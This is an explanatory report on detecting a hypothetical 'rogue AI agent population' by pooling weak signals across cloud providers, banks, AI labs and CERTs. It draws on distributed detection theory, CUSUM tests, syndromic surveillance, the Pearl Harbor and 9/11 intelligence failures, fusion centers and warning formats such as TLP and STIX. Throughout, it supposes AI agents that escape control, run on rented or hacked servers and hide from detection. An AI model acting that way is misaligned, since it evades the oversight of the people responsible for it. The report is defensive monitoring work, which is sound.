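Forensic scientists disagree about whether an expert should pass a likelihood ratio to someone else. Lund and Iyer argued that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions and doesn't justify handing one person's ratio to another. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) criticize this position in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. The dispute bears on what a cloud should send to its partners. If it reports only a ratio of 20, partners can't see the guess about rogue agents' behavior that went into it. If it reports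 that 4% of its ordinary accounts show the sign, each partner can combine that measurement with its own guess.

### How probable is probable enough

A probability of 7% may justify a phone call but not a suspension. The break-even odds for an action are the cost of a false alarm divided by the loss that acting would avoid if the alarm is true. Andersson and colleagues assume that control measures against West Nile virus cost €0.5 million and, in their scenario for a large spring outbreak, reduce losses from €10.1 million to €6.3 million. That saves €3.8 million, so acting is worthwhile once the odds exceed 0.5/3.8, a probability of about 12%.

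The same number of sick horses can fall on either side of such a threshold, depending on the season. Mosquitoes spread the disease, so the starting odds in winter were only about 1 to 1,000. Five cases in a winter week had a likelihood ratio of 20, which left the odds too low to justify acting under the model. In the spring scenario, the starting odds were about 1 to 60 and five cases had a ratio of 59. That brought the odds close to even, which was high enough to justify acting.

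Suppose that asking another company about a suspicious server account costs $500, wrongly suspending the account costs an honest business $200,000, and finding a rogue population early avoids $1 million of harm. Asking is worthwhile if the odds of a rogue population are above 1 to 2,000, so the CERT's signal alone would justify it. Suspending the account requires odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%, which the four signals reach only if they are independent. The harm avoided is the least certain of these figures, and it shrinks the longer the institutions wait.

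### When each institution sends only an alarm

These calculations assume that somebody can read all four signals, but each institution would probably watch its own records and contact the others only when something looked bad enough. Engineers studied the same arrangement in radar networks, where sending all the raw data was expensive. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the standard theory of detection to such networks. In the basic model, each site makes an observation and sends one of a few permitted messages to a center, which makes the final decision.

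If institutions share only alarms, they can lose the weak evidence they would need to combine. Suppose each institution reports an account only if its own signal puts the probability above 1%. The CERT's signal puts it at 0.2%, and the other three signals put it lower. None of the four institutions reports the account, even though their combined evidence would put the probability at 55%.

They could report at a lower level of suspicion, but whether that helps depends on how the center uses the reports. Imagine that a cloud and a bank can each choose between two settings. The strict one catches 50% of rogue accounts and flags 1% of ordinary ones, while the loose one catches 80% and flags 10%. If their observations are independent, the results are:

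| Settings | When the center acts | Rogue accounts caught | False alarms per 10,000 ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution, strict | On its alarm | 50% | 100 |
| Both strict | Only if both report | 25% | 1 |
| Both loose | Only if both report | 64% | 100 |
| Both strict | If either reports | 75% | 199 |
| Both loose | If either reports | 96% | 1,900 |

A cloud provider working alone would probably reject the loose setting, which flags 1,000 ordinary accounts in every 10,000. If a bank checks the provider's reports, the loose setting catches more rogue accounts for the same number of false alarms. But if the bank then switched to the strict setting without telling the provider, the two together would catch only 40% of rogue accounts.

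In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis gives the general result that when the sites' observations are independent, each site should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error and on the rules that the other sites and the center follow. He warns against reading the messages sites send to the center as local verdicts, because the most useful messages may be very poor decisions on their own. This is awkward for companies because they usually judge a fraud or abuse team by how many of its alarms turn out to be right.

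Finding the best set of thresholds is hard even in theory. If each site can report only yes or no, the center has 168 possible rules for combining reports from four sites and 7,581 for five, counting only rules under which an extra alarm never lowers suspicion (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*). A common shortcut is to adjust one site at a time while holding the others fixed. No step of this method makes the network worse, but it can stop short of the best solution (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007, *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*).

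Chamberland and Veeravalli report, however, that in most detection problems the first few bits of a message carry most of the useful information. Two bits would let a cloud choose among four levels of suspicion instead of two, so it could report the 0.2% account as "slightly odd" without revealing anything else about the customer. In some standard problems with many similar sensors and limited total communication capacity, one bit from each of many sensors works better than detailed reports from a few. That result transfers poorly to a cloud, a bank, an AI lab and a CERT, because they are few and observe different things.

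The theory also relies heavily on the sites' observations being independent. Tsitsiklis points out that this assumption fails when the sites share a source of noise or don't know what the signal looks like. Both problems arise in a search for rogue agents, since thieves produce noise at every institution and nobody knows how a rogue population would behave. Without independence, comparing a likelihood ratio with a threshold may no longer be the best rule for a site, and computing the best rule is generally intractable.

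Passing a report down a line, from the cloud to the lab to the bank, needs no center. For two sites, Viswanathan and Varshney show that the best line performs at least as well as the best arrangement with a separate center. But in a long line, delays accumulate, one broken link does great damage, and the chance of missing a target falls much more slowly as sites join than it does with a center.

### Detecting a rise over time

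A growing population might cause a series of slightly busy weeks, none of them alarming on its own. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can detect this kind of drift by adding up small excesses until they become hard to explain as chance. *Distributed Detection/Isolation Procedures for Quickest Event Detection* (2011) credits Page with the test and Moustakides with proving that, under standard assumptions, it minimizes the worst average detection delay for a given rate of false alarms.

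Suppose a CERT normally receives ten reports a week of unexplained AI software on hacked servers and wants to notice a rise to fourteen. Each week it subtracts 12, the midpoint, from the number of reports and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

| Week | Reports | Reports minus 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
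| 4 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 13 | +1 | 6 |
| 7 | 16 | +4 | 10 |

A rule requiring 20 reports in a single week would not have triggered at any point. CUSUM raises an alarm in week 5 if the threshold is 5, and in week 7 if it is 10. If ordinary reports arrive independently, the lower threshold produces a false alarm about every six months and the higher one about every three years. In this example, waiting two more weeks makes false alarms roughly seven times rarer.

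Real reports tend to arrive in clusters, for example after a news story about hacked servers, so false alarms are more common than the calculation suggests. *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection* (2009) found that the false alarm probability of a CUSUM-based scheme depends crucially on how often the background data contain extreme values. A CERT would therefore have to set its threshold from its own history of reports.

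Several institutions can each run a CUSUM and send only their alarms to a center. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) considers a rise that may begin at different times in different places, and has the center act on the first alarm it receives. If the thresholds are high enough to make false alarms very rare, this detects the earliest rise almost as well as any method could. Another scheme waits until every site's total is high. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) cites a proof by Mei that this scheme's delay approaches that of a center with all the data as false alarms become very rare. But the proof assumes that the change reaches every site at once. A population that lived on hacked machines might never raise a bank's total, and then the center would never detect it.

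In a third design, the center asks for more information as its suspicion grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (Ren, 2015) describes a system in which the center tells the sites which observations are worth sending and updates those instructions as the CUSUM total changes. This suits companies reluctant to share customer data, because they would share little in quiet periods and more when there was a reason.

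### The record of syndromic surveillance

Public health agencies have pooled weak signals for more than two decades. Syndromic surveillance, which appeared in the late 1990s, tracks information available before a diagnosis, such as emergency room complaints, calls to health lines and sales of diarrhea medicine. Like the records of a cloud provider or a bank, each item has an innocent explanation. But health agencies have advantages that investigators of rogue agents lack, including past outbreaks to learn from and microbes that don't deliberately hide.

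The trade between speed and false alarms is clearest in a simulation of an anthrax attack on the area around Norfolk, Virginia. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, added 3,000 simulated outbreaks to real records of clinic visits and ran a CUSUM on the result. They compared its alarms with the first positive blood test, which on average came about four days after the release:

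| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Outbreaks detected before the blood test | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | About 1 day | About 8 hours |

Buckeridge and colleagues note that some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could erase even the better gain.

Syndromic surveillance did worse with real outbreaks in New York City. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed 236 alarms for vomiting and diarrhea from November 2001 to August 2004. The system detected seasonal waves of norovirus and rotavirus, but none of the 49 outbreaks that doctors, schools and others reported to the city. In 36 of those outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency room.

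One of the missed outbreaks made about 150 children at a school ill and sent 65 of them to a single hospital, which didn't yet supply data. When the researchers later added its records, the system produced an alarm for diarrhea in the school's ZIP code, based on six cases when 0.2 were expected. The alarm ranked only 25th among the 138 local ones, too ordinary to prompt an investigation. The software had split one strong signal into two weak ones by counting vomiting and diarrhea separately. Analyzing the two together and looking at school-age children would have helped, but running every such combination each day would have added 296 alarms a year. Investigators who try every pairing of cloud, bank and lab records would also get many extra alarms.

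England's syndromic surveillance system combines health-line calls, two kinds of family doctor records and emergency room visits. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) states that only about 0.8% of the system's statistical alarms lead to public health action. In the paper's simulations, the system always detected a flu pandemic, but its best data source took 47 to 102 days, depending on how fast the disease spread. The system usually missed contaminated-water outbreaks that made fewer than 1,000 people sick.

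In those simulations, records of out-of-hours doctor visits in one rural area covered 7% of the population and revealed 5% of the smallest water outbreaks. With full coverage, they revealed 93%. Emergency room data revealed none of the water outbreaks even with full coverage, because so few people with a mild illness go to an emergency room. Adding more clouds to a warning scheme could therefore help a lot in detecting agents that rent servers, but might not help at all with those on household devices.

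Pooling different kinds of data has had more modest results. *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness* simulated outbreaks in rural China and found that combinations of clinic visits, pharmacy purchases and school absences detected more of them than single sources did. The gain was largest when the false alarm rate was above 10%, which few agencies would tolerate.

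Pharmacy data can provide a longer lead. According to *Drug sales data analysis for outbreak detection of infectious diseases*, one American study found that sales of electrolyte drinks revealed children's respiratory and diarrheal outbreaks an average of 2.4 weeks before hospital diagnoses did (margin of error 0.1 to 4.8 weeks). Sales came first in 12 of 18 outbreaks. In *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries*, Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues (2026) describe a French system that found seasonal epidemics 2.25 weeks before doctors' reports, with no false alerts. They also describe a Canadian system in which sales of stomach medicine showed no clear relation to outbreaks. Seasonal epidemics are much easier to detect than a first rogue population would be, because they are large and arrive every year.

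These systems have also performed better in simulations than on real outbreaks. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies. Detection rates were below 50% in the studies of real outbreaks that reported one, but generally above 70% in simulations. The review found no conclusive evidence that the method works for waterborne disease. For now, any detection rate for rogue agents would also have to come from simulations.

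Confirming an alarm can take longer than raising it. After a citywide rise in vomiting and diarrhea on February 16–17, 2004, New York sent 20 specimen kits to clinics. Ten children returned samples, and the virus results arrived on March 24, more than five weeks after the alarm. The city at least had a laboratory test that could identify the cause. The closest equivalent for a suspected rogue AI population is reading an agent's transcripts or inspecting its server.

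## Intelligence failures and the fusion centers that followed

Unlike public health agencies, which know what an outbreak looks like, intelligence agencies sometimes have to recognize a kind of attack they have never seen. They have to do this while the enemy hides and the reports are scattered among organizations that keep secrets from one another. Anyone looking for the first rogue agent population would be in a similar position. The United States has investigated its intelligence failures in unusual detail, so we can trace who held each piece of evidence and why it went no further.

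### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the defense analyst Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan's attack of December 7, 1941 could have surprised a government that was reading Japan's diplomatic codes. She wrote that the failure was "not for want of the relevant materials", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. She distinguished signals, such as the decoded cables and ship movements that pointed to the real attack, from noise, the much larger mass of mistaken or conflicting information around them. National security officials came to call this dilemma "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

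Much of the noise was reasonable evidence for something else. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines as other targets the intelligence suggested, and adds that earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. In hindsight this looked like obvious preparation for an air raid, but at the time American codebreakers were also reading Japanese questions about ships in other ports, and nobody in Washington passed the message to the commanders in Hawaii.

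The last warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor came less than an hour before the first bombs fell. Two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu saw a large formation of aircraft approaching and phoned in a report. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California that morning and told the soldiers not to worry about it.

Wohlstetter concluded that people can pick a signal out of noise only if they are already listening for it, or for a range of signals that includes it. The officer had a reasonable but wrong explanation for a large formation of aircraft. A cloud provider's abuse desk that expects payment fraud would be in the same position looking at a rogue agent's account.

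### The search for al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar

Sixty years later, several US agencies held pieces of information about the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, follows these pieces from office to office. The most valuable concerned Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the nineteen hijackers.

The CIA had tracked al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, and it knew that he had a US visa. It lost his trail that month in Bangkok and didn't add him to the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted an embassy or a border post. In March 2000, the CIA's Bin Ladin unit received a cable reporting that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Several people opened it, but nobody acted on it. The desk officer who had followed the Kuala Lumpur travelers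 had moved on to other work by then.

The FBI needed this information because it was responsible for finding suspected terrorists inside the United States. From October 2000, it was also investigating the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. In January 2001, an informant who worked with both agencies looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and was 90% certain that it showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. This identification connected al-Mihdhar to the FBI's own case. But the informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer at the interviews usually didn't translate for the FBI agent beside him, although the two were friends. The CIA recorded the identification only in internal reports that the FBI couldn't read.

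On June 11, 2001, FBI and CIA staff met in New York. An FBI analyst showed the Cole investigators photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why someone had been following these people. She had found National Security Agency (NSA) reports on the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but they carried an instruction not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. A CIA analyst in the room knew about al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the New York meeting, al-Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

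An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA finally connected the evidence. A colleague had asked her to go through the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. On August 21, she found the cable about al-Hazmi, about 17 months after it had arrived, and immediately understood its importance. The next day, immigration officials confirmed that al-Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist by August 24, but it was of little use against people already in the country.

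A request to look for al-Mihdhar reached the FBI's New York office on August 28. The analyst who wrote it wanted a quick start, but she marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days, until September 27. When one of the Cole investigators asked to join the search, she told him he couldn't because of "the wall", a set of rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood these rules. The existing Cole case already allowed him to search, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with him.

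The search went instead to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and a hotel, and on September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles. The two hijackers had been using their real names. The Commission believes that more people using a different approach might have found them, though only with luck, and that the authorities could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case.

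### The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent headquarters a memo about the number of suspicious people taking aviation courses in Arizona. He raised the possibility that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa data on applicants. Williams's name and the memo's date come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005).

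The memo's addressees included the managers of two FBI units, but no manager at headquarters saw it before September 11. Two counterterrorism agents in New York also received it, and their office did nothing. The FBI agents in Minneapolis who investigated a suspicious flight student a month later could have used it most, but they had never heard of it.

That student was Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. The Minneapolis office opened an investigation on August 15, and immigration officials arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plan and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for a criminal warrant. An intelligence warrant required proof that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power, which could be a terrorist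 organization. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the bureau's lawyers didn't think that connection was enough.

Better evidence existed, but the FBI learned of it only after the attacks. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was cooperating with American investigators, had seen Moussaoui in the Afghan training camps. The British government had held a request for information on Moussaoui since August 21, but it had many other terrorism inquiries and didn't treat this one as a priority. The FBI's London office raised the request again on September 3, as an aside after a meeting about something more urgent. When the office renewed it on September 11, Britain learned within two days that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp. The 9/11 Commission thinks either piece of information would have ended the dispute over the warrant.

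Other agencies did hear about Moussaoui. On August 23, CIA director George Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's case and didn't raise it with the White House or the FBI. On September 4, the FBI sent a summary to six agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The summary gave the facts but left out the case agent's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. It also passed on the FAA's comment that Middle Eastern students were common at American flight schools, which made the case look more ordinary. A supervisor in Minneapolis thought the summary was so incomplete that he sent the case agent to the local FAA office in person, with no apparent result.

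The CIA also failed to connect information in its own records. In spring 2001, its analysts were studying a man they knew only as "Mukhtar", who seemed to be planning terrorist activity. According to a June report, a man called Khaled was recruiting people to join colleagues already in the United States and carry out attacks there. The CIA correctly identified him as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the organizer of the September 11 plot. On August 28, the Bin Ladin unit received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar. Nobody used this shared identifier to match the two sets of records. The CIA had earlier moved responsibility for Mohammed to a branch that caught fugitives, so no unit was responsible for analyzing new information about him.

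By late August, the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui case and the search for al-Mihdhar had all reached the same section of FBI headquarters, but nobody there is known to have considered them together.

### The Christmas Day plot of 2009

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit. The bomb failed to go off properly, and passengers overpowered him. By then, Congress had reorganized the intelligence agencies and created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to analyze terrorism intelligence from all of them.

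Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria in November to warn that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies had separate reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack and working with a Nigerian. The State Department misspelled Abdulmutallab's name when it checked its records after the visit, so it didn't notice at first that he had a US visa. Analysts at the CIA and the NCTC could have found most of the important reports in databases they had access to.

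A White House review concluded that the counterterrorism agencies had failed to "identify, correlate, and fuse into a coherent story" the intelligence they held. It found that they had no working system for following each lead to its end and holding someone accountable for it. As a result, no one connected the father's warning with the reports from Yemen, although several offices could have done so.

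The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 points of failure. According to Fox News' *A look at the points of error that resulted in attempted bombing*, one CIA division didn't search databases containing reports related to Abdulmutallab, and another CIA office searched for his name too narrowly and missed key reports. The last point, which emptywheel's *Nine Years After 9/11, Intelligence Community Still Missing Threats to US* (2010) quotes, was that analysts were mainly watching for attacks on American interests in Yemen and paid less attention to the chance that the same group would attack the United States itself.

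The two investigations disagreed about how much had changed since 2001. The administration argued that agencies had collected and shared the intelligence but failed to understand it. The committee saw some of the same failures as before September 11, according to Newsday's *Congress*, and put much of the blame on the NCTC. The committee had some grounds for the comparison with September 11, because the CIA had held back key reporting until after the attempt. But the withheld reporting explains only part of the failure, since a wider search of the available databases would have found other important reports.

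The director of national intelligence responded by setting up a team at the NCTC to pursue threats "thoroughly and exhaustively" and identify what other agencies should do next, the Daily Herald reported. He also warned that institutional and technical barriers still hindered information sharing. The team addressed a gap that another database could not have filled, because its job was to follow up on leads after someone noticed them.

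### Is "connecting the dots" the right description?

After both attacks, critics complained that the agencies had failed to "connect the dots". The phrase comes from a children's puzzle in which the dots are all printed, numbered and certain to form a picture. Intelligence analysts' clues come in no given order, most are unrelated to any plot, some belong to a different plot, and nobody knows how many are missing.

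Once people know how events turned out, they can easily disregard the signs that proved irrelevant. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and told another group nothing about the outcome. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more probable than those who were told none. Investigators who know about September 11 can't easily judge how the Phoenix memo would have looked in July.

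Officials also had a very large number of signs to sort through in 2001. The president received more than 40 intelligence articles related to bin Laden between January 20 and September 10. On May 24 alone, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of a possible terrorist cell in Canada. The FBI was running about 70 investigations that it connected to bin Laden. Its counterterrorism chief told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying the threat instead of two.

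The analysts also didn't know what kind of plot to look for. Nearly all the specific threats that summer pointed overseas. Domestic agencies were waiting for sleeper cells already inside the country, but the hijackers were foreigners who had recently entered it. Williams was more worried about a student putting a bomb on a plane than about one flying a plane into a building. The Commission doubts that acting on his memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously.

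These objections are convincing for the Phoenix memo, but they don't excuse what happened with al-Mihdhar. The CIA knew of a suspected terrorist with a US visa, and agencies already had a watchlist for such people. Without any theory about airplanes, officials could have added his name to it, told the Cole investigators about a photograph that linked him to their suspect, or asked a lawyer whether the wall really applied. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also found that the FBI lacked an effective analysis program, did not make full use of the surveillance law and was poorly organized to distribute information.

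It is unknown whether fixing these handoffs would have prevented the attacks. But an agency can improve its handoffs before it knows what the next attack will look like, whereas it can't train analysts to recognize a pattern nobody has seen. This favors starting with handoffs when trying to detect a rogue AI population. For example, a CERT that sends a cloud provider a suspicious address can ask for a reply by a certain date without any theory about AI.

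### Failures of access, attention and ownership

A warning can fail because the person who needs it can't get it, which is a failure of access. It can also fail because people who can get it don't look for it or see its importance, a failure of attention. And people may see that it matters while nobody has the job of following it up, which is a failure of ownership. Most of the episodes above involved more than one of these, so the last column gives the failure that seems to have done the most damage:

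| Evidence | Who held it | Who needed it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph linking al-Mihdhar to the Cole bombing | CIA | FBI investigators in New York | Access |
| Al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | CIA's Bin Ladin unit | FBI and immigration officials | Ownership |
| Phoenix memo | FBI headquarters | FBI agents in Minneapolis | Attention |
| Moussaoui's time in a training camp | Ressam, and sources available to Britain | FBI lawyers deciding on the warrant | Attention |
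| Mukhtar's real name | CIA's Bin Ladin unit | CIA analysts studying Mukhtar | Ownership |
| Reports on Abdulmutallab | CIA and NCTC | Officials who maintained the watchlists | Attention and ownership |

If every agency had been able to read every file, the Cole investigators would probably have learned about al-Mihdhar in early 2001. The other cases in the table might have changed little. The managers who missed the Phoenix memo were already on its address list, and wider access would have given them more to read. OpenAI's earlier warnings about its agents in May and June 2026 are similar, because one company owned all the records.

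Private set intersection and similar tools remedy poor access. If they found a match, someone would still have to notice it on a busy day, and someone would need the authority and time to pursue it.

Rules about access can also do harm when people misunderstand them. The wall kept the most experienced investigators out of the search for al-Mihdhar even though it didn't apply to them. A fraud analyst at a bank who isn't sure the law lets her answer a cloud provider's question would probably stay silent, because she can get into trouble for sharing too much and is unlikely to hear about any harm her silence causes.

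### What the fusion centers produced

Fusion centers were among the main American attempts to improve access. From 2003, states and cities set up these offices to combine police reports with federal intelligence. They belong to state and local governments, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provided much of their money and sent its own officers to work in them. By 2012, there were more than 70.

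That October, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* after a two-year bipartisan inquiry. Subcommittee staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS officers at the centers had filed from April 2009 through April 2010. Reviewers at DHS headquarters had cancelled 188 of them, or 31%, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated rules that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

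DHS published 386 unclassified reports from the sample, and only 94 had any connection to terrorism. Most of the 94 came out months after DHS received the information. More than a quarter appeared to duplicate a faster FBI process, and some drew on public websites or old news. One repeated material from a months-old Justice Department press release. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot.

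DHS could only estimate that federal spending on the fusion centers from 2003 to 2011 was between $289 million and $1.4 billion. Local agencies spent some of the grant money on flat-screen televisions, sport utility vehicles and hidden cameras. DHS also sent officers to the centers after as little as a week of training in intelligence reporting.

In one of the subcommittee's examples, the Illinois fusion center reported in November 2011 that someone in Russia had broken into a small water utility's control system and destroyed a pump. The utility's logs showed a connection from a Russian address, but it came from a contractor who had logged in five months earlier, at the utility's request, while on vacation in Russia. His username was in the log beside the address, but the center issued its report without calling him. The FBI and DHS later found no evidence of an intrusion. The center had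 linked a real foreign login to a real but unrelated pump failure.

### The defense of the centers

DHS called the subcommittee's findings "out of date, inaccurate and misleading", according to FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012). It argued that the data were two to three years old, that it had already corrected many of the problems, and that the investigators had refused to look at relevant intelligence. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate committee, also rejected the main conclusion. Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012) reports that he said the centers had generated hundreds of tips and leads for FBI investigations. He faulted the subcommittee for not reading the finished intelligence reports that analysts in Washington wrote from the centers' raw information.

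Lieberman's objection is serious because a fragment from a fusion center might look worthless alone and still help someone who held other fragments, which is the reason for pooling information. The subcommittee judged the centers mostly by what each report contained, so it could have missed some of this value. But a report that came out months late or repeated a press release was unlikely to help even someone who held other fragments.

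Police associations defended the centers' work against all kinds of crime, not just terrorism. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run the Justice Department's program for reporting suspicious activity, compared them to Interstate 95. The federal government built the highway to run from Maine to Florida, he said, knowing that local drivers would use it for short trips. He also told Government Executive that the centers had helped produce about 25,000 vetted reports of suspicious activity in the past year and train 250,000 officers. (These are police reports, separate from the suspicious activity reports that banks file.) The comparison is a fair argument for funding the centers, but his figures don't show how many of the 25,000 reports led to anything.

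The most prominent success that officials cited was in the case of the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) mentions. Analysts at Colorado's fusion center helped the FBI with an investigation already under way, which was useful but different from discovering a plot by combining scattered signals. PolitiFact weighed the Senate inquiry against the objections and concluded that the government had increased intelligence-sharing, but that there were serious questions about how well it worked.

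### Later audits

Later reviews were more favorable to the centers but left the main question open. In April 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, identified 91 instances of overlapping analytical work among fusion centers and four similar kinds of field office in eight urban areas. The House Homeland Security Committee's staff visited 32 centers and reported in July 2013 that the network was a national asset, but that the centers did not yet work together as well as they should. In late 2014, the GAO found that DHS still needed to account more accurately for the federal money going to the centers.

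DHS evaluated the centers every year. Its *2012 Fusion Center Assessment* collected data on their capabilities, partly to identify gaps and to help centers justify requests for grants. Such data can show whether a center has trained staff and a written plan for sharing warnings, but not whether its warnings are accurate or arrive in time. An organization set up to look for rogue AI agents could have the same difficulty, because it might go years without a real case to measure itself against.

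A simple remedy would be to test a center with invented cases. An auditor could plant matching records at several institutions and time how long the center takes to connect them, much as the anthrax researchers added simulated outbreaks to real clinic data. This would measure results directly, but only for the kinds of cases the auditor thought to invent.

### Civil liberties complaints

Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that fusion centers collect information about private citizens and share it with federal agencies and often with companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, had warned in 2007 that the centers would lead to "abuse and misuse" (EPIC, *Senate Report Finds Fusion Centers "Wasteful," Likely Violate Federal Privacy Laws*, 2012).

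Some of the cancelled reports support these warnings. One described a California motorcycle club's leaflet advising members how to behave when police stopped them. A DHS reviewer objected that the advice was legal and protected by the Constitution. In 2009, Missouri's center told police that support for certain minor presidential candidates could be a sign of militia membership, then withdrew the document after an outcry. Even if militia members did favor those candidates, a great many other people did too, which made the sign nearly useless as evidence and insulting to the candidates' supporters.

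DHS responded to such problems in 2009 with a longer privacy review. The subcommittee found that the review stopped most of the troubling reports from leaving the department but delayed reporting by months, which slowed useful warnings too. DHS also kept copies of the reports it had cancelled, which may have violated the Privacy Act, a federal law on government records about individuals.

Pooled records can also leak. In June 2020, activists published 269 gigabytes of files that hackers had taken from a Texas company that hosted websites for fusion centers and police departments. The files, known as BlueLeaks, included personal details of both suspects and officers. The hackers obtained files from more than 200 organizations without having to break into each one, because so many of them had used the same contractor.

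## How companies, banks and CERTs have shared warnings

Companies mostly exchange narrower information than the reports about people and events that fusion centers collected for the government. They share details such as an address, a file or an account name, which another company can look up in its own records. They have done this through organized schemes since the late 1990s, often with direct competitors. Several of these schemes had to deal with an opponent who was active at many companies at once and looked unremarkable at each, although none was designed to find rogue AI agents.

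### The path of a warning

Suppose a web-hosting company discovers that someone has broken into one of its GPU servers and installed a language model. The server keeps contacting an outside address that the staff don't recognize. Before warning others, the staff remove any information the recipients don't need, such as customers' names and files, and check that the address doesn't belong to a VPN or another shared service.

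Next they decide how far the warning may travel. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that a British government security center devised in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which dates from 2022:

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the sender gave it to |
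| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, but a recipient who ignores one may not get the next warning. They make companies more willing to share, but they can keep a warning from the person who needs it. Suppose the hosting company sends its warning to a bank under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and a fraud analyst there finds the address in a customer's login records. She can't tell the cloud provider that rents out the machine at that address unless the hosting company gives permission. The NSA's reports on the Kuala Lumpur meeting carried a similar restriction in 2001.

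The hosting company could describe the break-in by email, but large recipients get more warnings than they can read, so they need a format that software can process. A common one is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which the nonprofit MITRE developed with funding from DHS. A STIX message consists of linked entries. For the hacked server, one entry would hold the outside address as a search pattern, with a start date and, optionally, an expiry date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Another would describe the installed software. Both entries would carry the TLP label.

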